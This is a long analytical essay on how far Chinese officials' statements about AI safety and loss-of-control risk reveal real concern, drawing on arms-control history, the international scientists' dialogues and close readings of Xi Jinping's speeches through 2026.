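Chinese officials also habitually pair security with development, so they can defend almost any decision on AI by appealing to one or the other. They can tell critics who say a company is moving too fast that falling behind is itself a danger, and tell those who say new controls break a promise to share technology that security comes first. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, notes that the internet regulator's July initiative on AI agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Officials could use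 this to reject a foreign safety standard without opposing safety.

The Helsinki case is a reason not to treat such replies as conclusive. Moscow could cite the principle of non-intervention in the same document, and its critics kept up the pressure anyway. But those critics could point to a written commitment to human rights and had regular meetings to review it. Foreign governments have nothing comparable for China's promises about loss of control.

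### Predicting conduct without knowing belief

Entrapment, like officials' habit of acting on a leader's words, can make a statement useful for predicting conduct even if it reveals nothing about belief. Suppose Chinese leaders would certainly say that AI needs monitoring for loss of control, whether or not they were seriously concerned. An outsider who thought there was a 30% chance that they were seriously concerned would still think so after hearing the statement. But the outsider might change a forecast of whether China will make tests for loss of control compulsory. The chances in the first two rows of the table are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them.

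| | No earlier statement | After a statement that others can hold them to |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned leaders require tests | 60% | 70% |
| Unconcerned leaders require tests | 20% | 40% |
| Outsider's forecast that China will require tests | 32% | 49% |
| Belief that leaders are concerned, if they do require tests | 56% | 43% |

The statement raises the forecast by 17 points, mostly because it gives unconcerned leaders a reason to act. That also makes compulsory tests weaker evidence that the leaders are concerned, so an outsider who sees China keep its word should be slower to conclude that it meant what it said. Repeated contact with people who are concerned about AI risk can sometimes change a government's beliefs, but entrapment doesn't depend on that.

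The example also assumes that leaders don't expect anyone to hold them to their words. Western European leaders probably didn't during the Cold War, when their talk of a united continent seemed unlikely to require anything of them. A government that knows what happened to them, or to Moscow after Helsinki, can protect itself by speaking vaguely and mentioning a competing principle. Leaders could make such a statement at little risk whether or not they were concerned about AI risk. Unconcerned leaders would be more reluctant to promise a particular test by a particular date, so such a promise would be evidence of what Beijing believes as well as what it is likely to do.

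## How repeated contact can turn borrowed language into conviction

Some of the Chinese scientists and diplomats who work on AI risk have spent years in meetings with foreigners who fear a catastrophe. Such contact can lead a state's officials and experts to adopt a group's norms, which political scientists call socialisation. Unlike entrapment, which can change what a government does without changing anyone's mind, socialisation changes what people believe. Chinese participants who first borrowed the foreigners' language to fit in may by now believe what they are saying and tell the leadership the same.

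### Three reasons to conform

Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) studies how this worked among Chinese arms-control officials between 1980 and 2000. Johnston chose China as a hard case because its leaders had a long tradition of power politics and arms control directly affects a country's security. The book draws on more than 120 interviews with Chinese, North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners, according to a review by David Ambrosetti (2010). Johnston describes three processes, each with different implications for what happens once nobody is watching.

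| Process | Why newcomers conform | What to expect once the audience has gone | Johnston's main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking | They don't yet know the rules, and copying others is safe | Routines continue out of habit until they become costly | Working methods at the Conference on Disarmament |
| Social influence | They want status and fear disapproval | Conduct slips back | The nuclear test ban treaty |
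| Persuasion | They have come to believe something new about how the world works or what is right | Conduct continues, even at some cost | The ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security dialogue |

Johnston counts all three processes as socialisation, but only persuasion changes beliefs. Rosemary Foot notes in another review that his definition includes conduct that fits a group's norms without any change of belief. She also points out that the book is about individuals and groups, not whole states. A Chinese diplomat convinced by foreigners still has to convince the government in Beijing.

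### How China acquired arms-control specialists

China joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980. Its diplomats copied the forum's working methods, learning to draft working papers and argue on technical grounds instead of making political speeches. This required specialists, so the foreign ministry trained and recruited them. These specialists competed with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment, and they took over coordinating policy between ministries as negotiations became faster and more complicated. Johnston argues that many officials now had a professional stake in China's continued participation.

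Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000) that this led the ministry to open a department for arms control and disarmament, with four divisions, in 1997. The department then expanded while the ministry as a whole was shrinking.

Some of the copying was shallow. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy, and about three months later China issued a 34-page paper on arms control that contained little new information. China also made a habit of reporting its arms trade to a UN register every year, but it stopped in protest when the United States listed American arms sales to Taiwan there, because Taiwan mattered more to Beijing than keeping up the reports.

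### The nuclear test ban

In October 1993 China promised to help conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. Rebecca Johnson (2013) recounts in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* that China kept testing once or twice a year during the talks. The other four declared nuclear powers had stopped, apart from a last French series that ended in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, lodged formal protests. China carried out its last test in July 1996, announced a moratorium and signed the treaty on 24 September.

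Gill and Medeiros call this the first time China accepted a multilateral and verifiable cap on its own weapons. The army and the weapons scientists, who bore the burden, had deep reservations.

Johnston rules out material explanations for China's signing of the treaty before attributing it to social influence. The treaty did not add to China's relative power, since it made modernising Chinese warheads harder. Johnston also looked for side payments and sanctions that might have induced China to sign, and judged them unimportant. The remaining explanation was China's concern for its image. Chinese negotiators sought compromises that would spare their country condemnation, especially from non-Western states, and let it appear a responsible major power. The government described the moratorium as partly "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

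Japanese aid may have affected the timing of a test or two, but it is a weak explanation for China giving up nuclear testing altogether. Gill and Medeiros report that Japan suspended grant aid over the tests in 1995, and that some analysts thought China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. But China tested again in 1996 while the grants were still frozen, and Japan never suspended its much larger loans.

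China once limited its nuclear trade with Iran in exchange for a benefit from the United States. In 1997 the United States offered to activate a dormant agreement on civil nuclear cooperation, and China promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. Late that year a Chinese foreign ministry official implied to Gill and Medeiros that China could resume nuclear trade with Iran.

China may also have given up less by signing the test ban than it seems. According to CISAC, China already had an effective deterrent, and it insisted that the treaty take effect only after every state capable of testing had joined. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

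In 2013 Johnson wrote that no signatory had conducted a nuclear test since signing. That doesn't show conviction, because other governments would detect and condemn any large explosion. A very small one might escape notice, and The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* discusses an American allegation, made in early 2026, that China carried out a test in 2020. If the allegation is right, China's restraint depended on whether other governments could detect a test.

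### What critics say about Johnston

Ambrosetti doubts that anyone can separate reputation from material interest as neatly as Johnston does. Officials with high standing abroad can use it to gain money and influence, and powerful states help decide whom the world condemns. Ambrosetti finds the chapter on persuasion the least convincing, because it relies on official speeches and media coverage and does not convincingly rule out the simpler explanation that China joined the ASEAN forum to counter American pressure.

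Mark Olson (2012), reviewing the book in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points to the secrecy of Chinese security policy and the age of Johnston's anonymous interviews, which date from 1996 to 2001. Olson also objects that Johnston examines how foreigners influenced the Chinese but not the reverse.

Johnston does discuss failures, including China's refusal to join the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and its resistance to criticism of its human rights record. Ambrosetti suggests that the campaign against mines influenced Beijing less because it bypassed the usual negotiations between states and relied on noisy private organisations. If so, scientists and campaigners who want to influence Chinese AI policy may have more success in meetings that Beijing regards as official or at least respectable.

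### From concession to habit

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink describe a longer sequence, known as the spiral model, in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). A repressive government first attracts foreign critics, then denies that they have any right to interfere. When denial begins to harm its interests, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners. Change at this stage results largely from rhetorical entrapment. Later the government ratifies treaties and changes its laws, and its officials appeal to the norm regardless of who is listening. In the last stage they follow it routinely.

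In this model, an insincere concession can start a real change. It gives critics at home some protection, and officials who keep defending their conduct in the language of human rights may come to take that language seriously.

The model's weakness is that a government can stop at concessions for decades. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that states that had ratified more treaties were no less repressive, which suggests that many do. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink developed the model mainly from smaller states more exposed to foreign pressure than China is. In a 2013 sequel, they accepted that they had said too little about how governments get from commitment to compliance. The model is also hard to disprove, because an observer can call almost any statement a tactical concession and wait indefinitely for the next stage. For AI, the model's most useful test is whether Chinese officials talk about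 catastrophic risk the same way to every audience.

### From the scientists' dialogues to a Chinese institute

Regular contact over catastrophic AI risk began in 2023. That May, Zeng Yi and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Chinese and Western scientists held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety near Oxford. Andrew Yao is one of the series' main conveners. The second dialogue, in Beijing, produced a list of red lines that no AI system should cross. The third, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcing them, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

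Meanwhile, Britain and the United States had founded AI safety institutes, and Singer and colleagues describe how Chinese experts came to want one too. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Over the following months, rival institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that supposedly represented a Chinese institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, linked existing bodies in a network, which avoided the need to choose between rivals.

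The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. AI Frontiers lists the association's leaders in 2025 as Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of a research institute under the industry ministry, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its main public spokesperson. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, has confirmed that the government backs the association.

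These institutions copy much of their practice from abroad. The Chinese companies' safety pledge of December 2024 closely follows promises that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul that May. The association reissued the pledge in July 2025, this time without DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had fulfilled them by then, although foreign companies' compliance was patchy too.

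The Shanghai AI Laboratory copied procedures, which is more useful than copying language. It published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models and used software from the British institute to test Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as strategic deception. Researchers who run such tests see the results for themselves, and may come to believe in a danger they began studying because foreigners were studying it. In arms control, too, copied procedures created the specialists who later argued for restraint.

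### Did Xi borrow "global public good"?

Scott Singer has offered a specific example of foreign ideas reaching China's top leadership. After Xi led a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, Singer wrote in a DigiChina forum on the session that Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" was "directly borrowed from international statements like the 2024 Venice Statement". If that were right, it would be a rare case of an outsider tracing a leader's words to a meeting with foreign scientists.

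The two texts don't match well. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists in Venice asked governments "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Economists use the term for something that benefits everyone and that nobody can easily be prevented from enjoying, which reasonably describes avoiding a worldwide catastrophe. Xi applied the term to AI itself. In the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), AI "can be an international public good that enriches all of humanity", and the next sentence is about helping poorer countries build up their technology. Xi's warning about risks is in the paragraph before.

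Chinese speakers had also used the phrase before the Venice meeting.

| Date | Who used the phrase | What they called a public good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2024 | Xue Lan and several Chinese institutions, in a report | AI safety |
| 3 September 2024 | Mao Ning, foreign ministry spokesperson | Help for developing countries with AI |
| 8 September 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists in Venice | AI safety |
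| 25 April 2025 | Xi Jinping, at the Politburo | AI |

CGTN's *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation* (2024) quotes Mao as saying that China would "continue to provide" such goods, so the usage wasn't new even then. Xi's sentence is much closer to Mao's than to the scientists'. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, read Xi's statement as a commitment to the developing world.

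Xue's report raises the possibility that the Western scientists instead borrowed the phrase from a Chinese colleague, since Xue was the report's lead drafter and took part in the Venice dialogue two months later. Olson accused Johnston of overlooking this kind of influence. After Venice, both sides used the phrase. Tsinghua AIR put it in the headline of *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), and in March 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a paper on the idea by Chinese and Western authors, including Singer.

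Officials who had never heard of the Venice meeting could easily have written Xi's sentence, so it is almost no evidence of borrowing. His paragraph on risk is a better place to look for the scientists' influence. It called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the Venice signatories had asked governments to detect AI incidents and prepare contingency plans. But Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, point out in the same forum that similar mechanisms were already in the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms and in a revised national emergency plan. Xue's committee wrote those norms, so he may have influenced the leadership, but probably not by bringing a phrase back from Venice.

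### A seat abroad and little power at home

A less hopeful explanation is that Chinese experts talk about catastrophe because it gets them into influential meetings. Singer and colleagues, who believe the experts are sincere, still call the association a "passport" for the party's leaders. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name. The Third Plenum had promised a system for supervising AI safety, but the association does not supervise anyone. In April 2025, the Politburo invited Zheng Nanning to lecture. He was not among the association's listed leaders, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University described him in the forum as an "old-school" machine learning researcher.

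Singer and colleagues had named the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of the association's influence at home. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the event as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. The association hosted well-attended panels there on subjects such as how to verify an AI agreement. But AI Frontiers judged afterwards that the association had taken little substantive action, and that Chinese policy still put growth ahead of safety.

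The experts do have some influence, however. Academics are a main route by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work. Experts who want a seat abroad could also still gain influence later. China's arms-control diplomats began by copying what they saw in Geneva, and it took 17 years for them to get their own department. But those diplomats worked inside a ministry and had a formal role in decisions, whereas the association's experts mostly advise from outside.

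### Telling persuasion from imitation

One test of conviction is whether experts keep raising a risk after foreign audiences lose interest in it. In early 2025 the American government turned away from AI safety, and France and India announced institutes of their own without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. Experts who were copying the latest fashion would have dropped the subject, but the association's founding document, presented in Paris that February, kept it. This is modest evidence of conviction among the drafters, although they may have been copying the older British institute, since they listed its three main functions.

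The document can also be compared across languages, since Singer and colleagues print it in English and Chinese. Both versions mention catastrophic and existential risks, which counts against the idea that the drafters reserved such words for foreigners. But only the English version includes "thresholds" for early warning. The Chinese request, simply for early warning, would be easier to satisfy.

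It is harder to show that contact with foreigners caused anyone's concern, because some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic AI risk by the late 2010s, and worried people are the most likely to accept an invitation to discuss it. Better evidence would come from participants who had shown no interest beforehand. The association includes the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research centre under the industry ministry that had little connection with AI safety. If its staff began to argue for stricter testing in internal meetings, contact would be a plausible reason.

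People who have changed their minds can also be expected to accept some conclusions that are inconvenient for them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a leading figure in the dialogues, had warned about releasing powerful models openly. When Fu announced the association, she publicly disagreed with him, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. She may well believe this, as many Western researchers do, but the argument also suits Chinese companies, which release many such models. It would be much stronger evidence of conviction if a member of the association asked Beijing to restrict those releases.

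The last test will come later, when Yao and Fu, who are both over 70, retire. Their replacements may be people who never attended the dialogues. The foreign ministry's arms-control department had permanent posts, so its work could outlast the diplomats who first went to Geneva, but the association had no such posts in 2025.

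## What official Chinese formulations fix, and what changes in them reveal

Chinese experts who want the leadership to take AI risk seriously usually have to argue in phrases the leadership has already approved. The Communist Party calls such a phrase a formulation, or *tifa*, and expects party and state bodies to repeat it exactly. "Safe, reliable and controllable" is one. Officials repeat formulations whatever they privately think, so an outsider learns very little from another repetition. A change in wording can be more informative because somebody had to propose it and other people had to agree to it.

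### How a phrase becomes official

*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes how the party arrives at new formulations. Officials argue about them in unpublished internal documents. For a major document, leaders appoint a drafting team and tell it roughly what they want. The team researches and writes a draft, and leaders and other interested officials comment on it at length. The responsible body, usually the Politburo, then approves the text. The report to a Party Congress takes about a year and attracts several thousand suggested changes.

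Choosing the phrase for a policy can be a separate task from deciding the policy. In 1986 a group working on political reform agreed on what it wanted to do, then spent two more days debating what to call it. It chose "building a socialist democracy", which went into the next Party Congress report. In 2013 the party began describing the role of markets in allocating resources as "decisive" instead of "fundamental", because it wanted to rule out the idea that it would tolerate excessive state interference.

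Some official phrases start below the top leadership. Xi's 2016 call for a "world-class military" very likely came from air force theorists, who had been writing about a "world-class air force" since at least 2013. Xi's line about keeping AI under human control may have a similar history, since the science ministry's expert committee used it first.

Once the leadership has published a phrase, officials repeat it to show loyalty, a practice known as *biaotai*, or declaring one's position. Leaving it out can look like resistance. On 1 June 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a speech on future industries that Xi had given in January. Two ministers echoed the speech in articles dated the same day, so they evidently knew in advance what to repeat. The industry minister's article in *People's Daily*, *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li,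 2026), opened by quoting Xi's formula about "leveraging comparative advantages". The science minister's article in *Qiushi*, *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance* (Yin, 2026), praised the speech.

Editors are exact about wording because the party checks their work. *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (Schoenhals 1992) traces this control more to party circulars than to ideology. The officials who drafted the circulars decided which words everyone else could use. In 1955, a junior editor took the *People's Daily* each morning to Hu Qiaomu, one of the party's chief ghost-writers, and wrote down his criticisms. They reappeared in 1978 as guidelines for newspapers. Schoenhals called the regulation of language "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state" (quoted in China Heritage, *Watching China Watching*).

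Scholars face similar checks. According to Wang, propaganda officials at some universities check publications for inaccurate terms after the ordinary editors have finished. Scholars also help spread new phrases. Within three days of Xi's speech in Shanghai, state television had explained it with the help of a Fudan University academic, in CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), which takes its title from the speech.

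The party justifies its attention to official wording by claiming that its formulations, or *tifa*, are scientifically accurate. "A minute difference in tifa is a massive difference in theory," the *People's Daily* wrote in 1978. Outsiders can make use of this careful wording without accepting the claim. Qian Gang, then director of the China Media Project, explained in remarks quoted by the Lowy Institute that rules govern what people in communist countries can say and how formulations change.

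### Which statements carry most weight

A phrase has more authority when more of the leadership has had to approve it. The table lists the main vehicles from most to least authoritative. Wang's account covers the collective documents and the newspapers but doesn't rank Xi's speeches or press remarks against them, so the positions of the speeches and remarks are approximate.

| Vehicle | Whose agreement it needs | Example on AI |
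|---|---|---|
| Party Congress report, plenum decision or five-year plan | The top leaders together, after long revision | July 2024: "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Xi's speech to a Politburo study session | Xi, and the officials who edit the published version | April 2025 and January 2026 |
| Xi's speech at a public event | Xi, and the officials who draft and clear it | July 2026, Shanghai |
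| Editorial or commentary in a leading party or state outlet | The propaganda authorities | July 2026: Xinhua's commentary on the Shanghai speech |
| Signed article by a minister or scholar | The author and the editors | September 2026: the state security minister's six risks |
| Remark at a press conference | The ministry concerned | September 2026: a Cyberspace Administration official's five kinds of risk |

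The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, according to CSET (2025). An outside expert lectures on one subject, and then Xi gives a speech. Most foreigners know these speeches only from the readout, which Xinhua publishes soon afterwards. ChinaTalk, an online newsletter, considered the April 2025 readout worth close attention because Xi rarely spoke about AI himself.

A statement can rank high in the table without being sincere. A plenum decision is good evidence of what the leaders could agree on and what officials will have to repeat, but weaker evidence of what any one leader believes, because a text that many people have revised may match nobody's opinion exactly. A minister's signed article has less authority but may show more clearly what the minister's institution worries about.

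### What a fixed phrase does to later speech

People can safely quote an official formulation to support their own arguments. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. Zhang Xin, writing for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, quoted the sentence and called it a fundamental guide to action. Zhang then listed the risks: biased algorithms, misuse of data, leaks of private information, deepfakes, lost jobs, ethical failures and "even" technology out of control. The published summary of Xi's speech had no such list, but Zhang could present it as an explanation of Xi's words. A scientist who worried mainly about technology getting out of control could have presented that concern in the same way.

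An official formulation makes it riskier to argue against it. In 2019 Zhang Zhiming, a department head at the Central Party School, told a student that it was wrong to say the party had changed "from a revolutionary party to a ruling party", although Xi's two predecessors had used those words. According to Wang, Zhang gave a much longer approved version and said that officials who used the short one were breaking party discipline. Since July 2026, a Chinese official who publicly dismissed loss of control as a foreign fantasy would likewise be contradicting Xi. The official could still argue for building AI faster, because Xi has called for that too.

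When everyone is supposed to use the same words, outsiders can also notice when someone doesn't. In 2002 the party's leader, Jiang Zemin, declared development its top priority. From 2014 Xi tried out several phrases that gave security equal weight, but major party and state documents in 2015 and 2016 still put development first, and propaganda outlets did little to spread Xi's alternatives. Wang infers from this that other leaders were resisting. In 2020 the leadership adopted the phrase "integrated approach to development and security". Chinese newspapers in one database used it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021.

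A changed phrase is usually more informative than a repeated one. Suppose that in a given year a concerned leadership has a 30% chance of strengthening its wording on AI risk, and an unconcerned one has a 10% chance. Stronger wording then has a likelihood ratio of 3. An outsider who initially saw a 30% chance that the leaders were concerned would raise it to 56% after stronger wording, but lower it only to 25% after a year without a change. These chances are invented, but the pattern holds whenever changes are uncommon and concerned leaders are more likely to make them.

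### Xi's wording from 2018 to July 2026

The next table compares Xi's main phrases in Chinese, because translations can hide a change or create one.

| Occasion | Chinese phrase | Literal meaning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018, study session on AI | 安全、可靠、可控 | Safe or secure, reliable, controllable | Xi repeated it in 2025 and July 2026 |
| April 2025, study session on AI | 前所未遇风险挑战 | Risks and challenges never met before | Absent from the full texts of both 2026 speeches |
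| April 2025, study session on AI | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | Systems for monitoring technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies | Xi repeated it in both 2026 speeches |
| January 2026, study session on future industries | 技术失控 | Technology out of control | Absent from the readout, but in the full text published in June |
| July 2026, Shanghai | 内生和衍生风险 | Risks from within AI and risks that follow from it | The foreign ministry kept it in its readout |
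| July 2026, Shanghai | 防范失控 | Prevent loss of control | The foreign ministry left it out of its readout |

English translations of the oldest phrase can mislead. In 2018 DigiChina translated it as "secure, reliable, and controllable". *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of the Shanghai speech, translates the same Chinese words as "safe, secure and controllable". Someone who compared only the translations might wrongly conclude that Xi had dropped reliability as a goal.

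A more significant difference comes just before it. In Chinese, Xi said that China has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), one of the phrases he had been trying out in 2014. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Foreign readers therefore saw a stronger commitment to safety than Chinese readers did. The Chinese sentence is a stock phrase about balance, so the English one is not evidence of new concern.

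The wording about risk did change in April 2025. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China had warned of risks "hard to foresee". In 2025 Xi called them "never met before", and according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, this was the first time China's leadership had described AI risks as unprecedented. Translators also use "unprecedented" for the opportunities, although the Chinese word for those is slightly different (前所未有). The difference is probably stylistic.

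But Xi dropped the phrase in Shanghai, where he paired AI's "great opportunities" with "challenges to governance" and used "unprecedented" to describe the pace of innovation. If adding the phrase was a sign of greater concern, dropping it should be weak evidence of less concern. It is weak because Xi was addressing foreign guests in Shanghai and Politburo members in 2025.

The April call for monitoring, warning and emergency response systems lasted better. In his Shanghai speech, Xi reused most of the sentence it came from, split between two passages. He recommended the three systems to all countries and said China was already improving its own laws, policies, norms and ethical principles. By then this was stock wording of the kind ministries copy into their own documents.

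The January 2026 session best illustrates how much a readout can leave out. In the summary that CSIS translated, Xi asked officials only to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). Four months later, *Qiushi* published the full Chinese text of the speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi 2026). In it, Xi repeats the three systems from 2025 and asks officials to prepare for new types of risk, "such as technology out of control, ethical failures and misuse of data". Outsiders who relied on the readout in February would have concluded that Xi had said nothing of interest about losing control of the technology.

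Editors may have revised the speech before publishing it, so the June text doesn't prove that Xi used those words in January. It does show that the leadership had approved them by 1 June, almost seven weeks before Shanghai, for a journal read mainly by party officials. Xi's speechwriters therefore didn't invent the phrase "loss of control" to please foreign guests. This makes it stronger evidence, for the same reason that other warnings in Chinese for Chinese readers deserve more trust. But the editors could still have had the coming conference in mind.

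The meaning also shifted between the two speeches. In January the subject was future industries in general, including nuclear fusion, biomanufacturing, brain-computer interfaces and robots, and "technology out of control" could have referred to any of them. In Shanghai the subject was AI. Xi said there that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control, a "the more, the more" structure that the official English translation lacks. Connecting the danger to AI's growing capability would be odd if Xi meant only rumours or leaked data. But the Chinese term doesn't specify who would lose control of what.

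### What specialists made of the changes

DigiChina asked specialists to comment on the April 2025 readout and the Shanghai speech. They disagreed about how much weight to give a few lines from 2025.

Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed in Xi's speech. Xi hadn't mentioned large language models, AI agents or superintelligence, and she saw few signs that the Politburo had revised its view of AI's challenges. Scott Singer saw an "apparent shift". He called the line about unprecedented risks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and thought the call for monitoring and emergency systems signalled that regulation was imminent. Wagner and Zhou took a middle position, arguing that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" Chinese policy. They thought a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for such a high-level document, but pointed out that most of its contents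 had precedents and that Xi had named no technology or scenario.

The 2026 texts support Wagner and Zhou. Xi kept one of the two phrases that Singer relied on, about monitoring and emergency systems, and dropped the other, about unprecedented risks. Toner was right that the 2025 readout was old-fashioned, but Xi has since become more specific. In Shanghai he asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions.

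Rebecca Arcesati and Xiaomeng Lu asked different questions about the Shanghai speech, so they can both be right. In DigiChina's second forum, Arcesati asked what Xi meant. She thought "loss of control" probably referred to AI systems running amok, but doubted that China's leaders were worried about alignment in AI safety researchers' sense of whether an AI system's goals match what people want. The best clue that they might be worried about alignment was the phrase "inherent and secondary risks", because an inherent risk could come from a flaw in the model's design.

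Arcesati also pointed to an essay published just before the speech in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal. She read it as favouring a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power as AI spreads. *Qiushi* also published a commentary dated 15 July, "Let technology always be a human tool", under the pen name Wen Ping. Two days later Xi called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity". A government could sincerely worry about people becoming dependent on machines without worrying that a machine might resist being shut down.

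The January text gives Arcesati's doubt some support. It lists technology out of control, alongside ethical failures and misuse of data, among the new risks of many industries. Xi's speechwriters may have applied a general worry about new technology to AI without a theory of how an AI system would escape control.

Lu asked why Xi had raised the subject at all. She noticed that AI risk used to come at the end of leaders' remarks or in a brief list with other matters, but was prominent in Shanghai, and that Xi had also spoken about it at a science conference a few days earlier. She called this "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic. The texts confirm her point about position, since risk was in the last of Xi's five points in January and the second of his four in Shanghai, although the sentence about loss of control came near the end.

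Lu's explanation is that Beijing has more reason to reassure foreigners as Chinese models catch up. That may explain why Xi said so much about AI risk in Shanghai in July. It explains less well why he also raised the subject in the January text, where he was speaking to the Politburo.

### Where this kind of reading goes wrong

A vague formulation lets people with opposite aims claim to be following it. In an article listing the dangers of AI, Zhang Xin accused Western governments of making them worse with technology blockades. The specialists in DigiChina's first forum also interpreted the same readout very differently. Singer saw growing concern about safety, while Paul Triolo saw a leadership that felt threatened by American controls and was determined to compete: "game on for AI supremacy".

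In an April 2025 speech, Xi used "controllable" in two senses. He called for AI to be "controllable" (可控), and for chips and basic software to be "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning that foreigners couldn't cut off the supply. An official who spent money on Chinese chips could therefore claim to be following Xi's call for control.

The party also seldom announces that it has dropped a phrase. It has openly condemned a few, such as the Cultural Revolution slogan "taking class struggle as the key link", but usually a phrase just stops appearing. Outsiders can't tell at first whether leaders have rejected it or a speechwriter has left it out. According to Wang, an analyst in 2014 could not have known that Xi's colleagues were resisting his new phrases about security. The disagreement became visible only in 2020, when the party adopted one of them. It may take as long to learn whether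 "unprecedented risks" has gone for good.

Outsiders tend to read too much into small changes. When Xi used the word "security" 91 times in his 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, many foreign analysts concluded that security had become more important than other policies. A party newspaper had warned against reading documents this way in 2012. David Bandurski of the China Media Project objected to the keyword charts that circulated in 2022, because people first have to know which phrases are the building blocks of party language. Counting a phrase across many articles is more useful, since it shows whether officials have adopted it. The China Media Project does this with a "heat index", described in Hong Kong Free Press (2019), that grades phrases in the *People's Daily* up to levels such as "blazing".

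Experts make mistakes too. Wang admits to some, and cites a Bloomberg story of 11 October 2022 headlined "Xi May Drop 'Development First' Slogan at China's Party Congress". Five days later, Xi kept the slogan with slightly different wording.

Accidental changes in wording make deliberate ones less informative. In the invented example above, stronger wording raised an outsider's belief from 30% to 56%. Suppose that speechwriters also reword the passage for style one year in five, and that outsiders mistake this for a stronger warning. The chance of an apparent strengthening becomes 44% under a concerned leadership and 28% under an unconcerned one. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6, so belief rises only to 40%. An outsider should therefore give more weight to a change that persists in later texts, as the call for monitoring and emergency systems has, than to one that appears once.

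By that standard, "loss of control" is in between. Xi has used it in two speeches, but in slightly different words, and leaders haven't yet fixed the wording as they have with "safe, reliable and controllable". The Party Congress due in 2027 will be a stricter test, because any phrase in its report will have survived many rounds of comments from officials who might have preferred to leave it out.

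## How a leader's phrase reaches ministries, plans and laws

In April 2025 Xi asked officials to build systems to monitor AI, warn of its risks and respond to emergencies. Over the next 17 months, officials put parts of that request into a technical guideline, a law, a five-year plan and a safety framework. An outsider can follow the phrase through these documents to see who used it, what they added and whether anyone gained a new duty.

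### Why officials pick up a leader's words

Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, and ministries compete for money and the right to regulate new fields. A speech by Xi helps them judge which proposals will succeed. Once he has called for an emergency-response system for AI, a ministry can quote him in support of emergency rules it may have wanted to write for years, and its rivals will find it harder to object.

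The Cyberspace Administration probably has a motive of this kind. It has not rushed to issue new binding rules since its rules on generative AI, but keeps its influence through TC260's annual safety frameworks, according to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* in the online newsletter Geopolitechs. TC260 presented the first two frameworks as ways of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Xinhua reported that the third framework's guiding principle is strengthening risk awareness and ensuring safety and control, which is the heading of one of Xi's four points in Shanghai.

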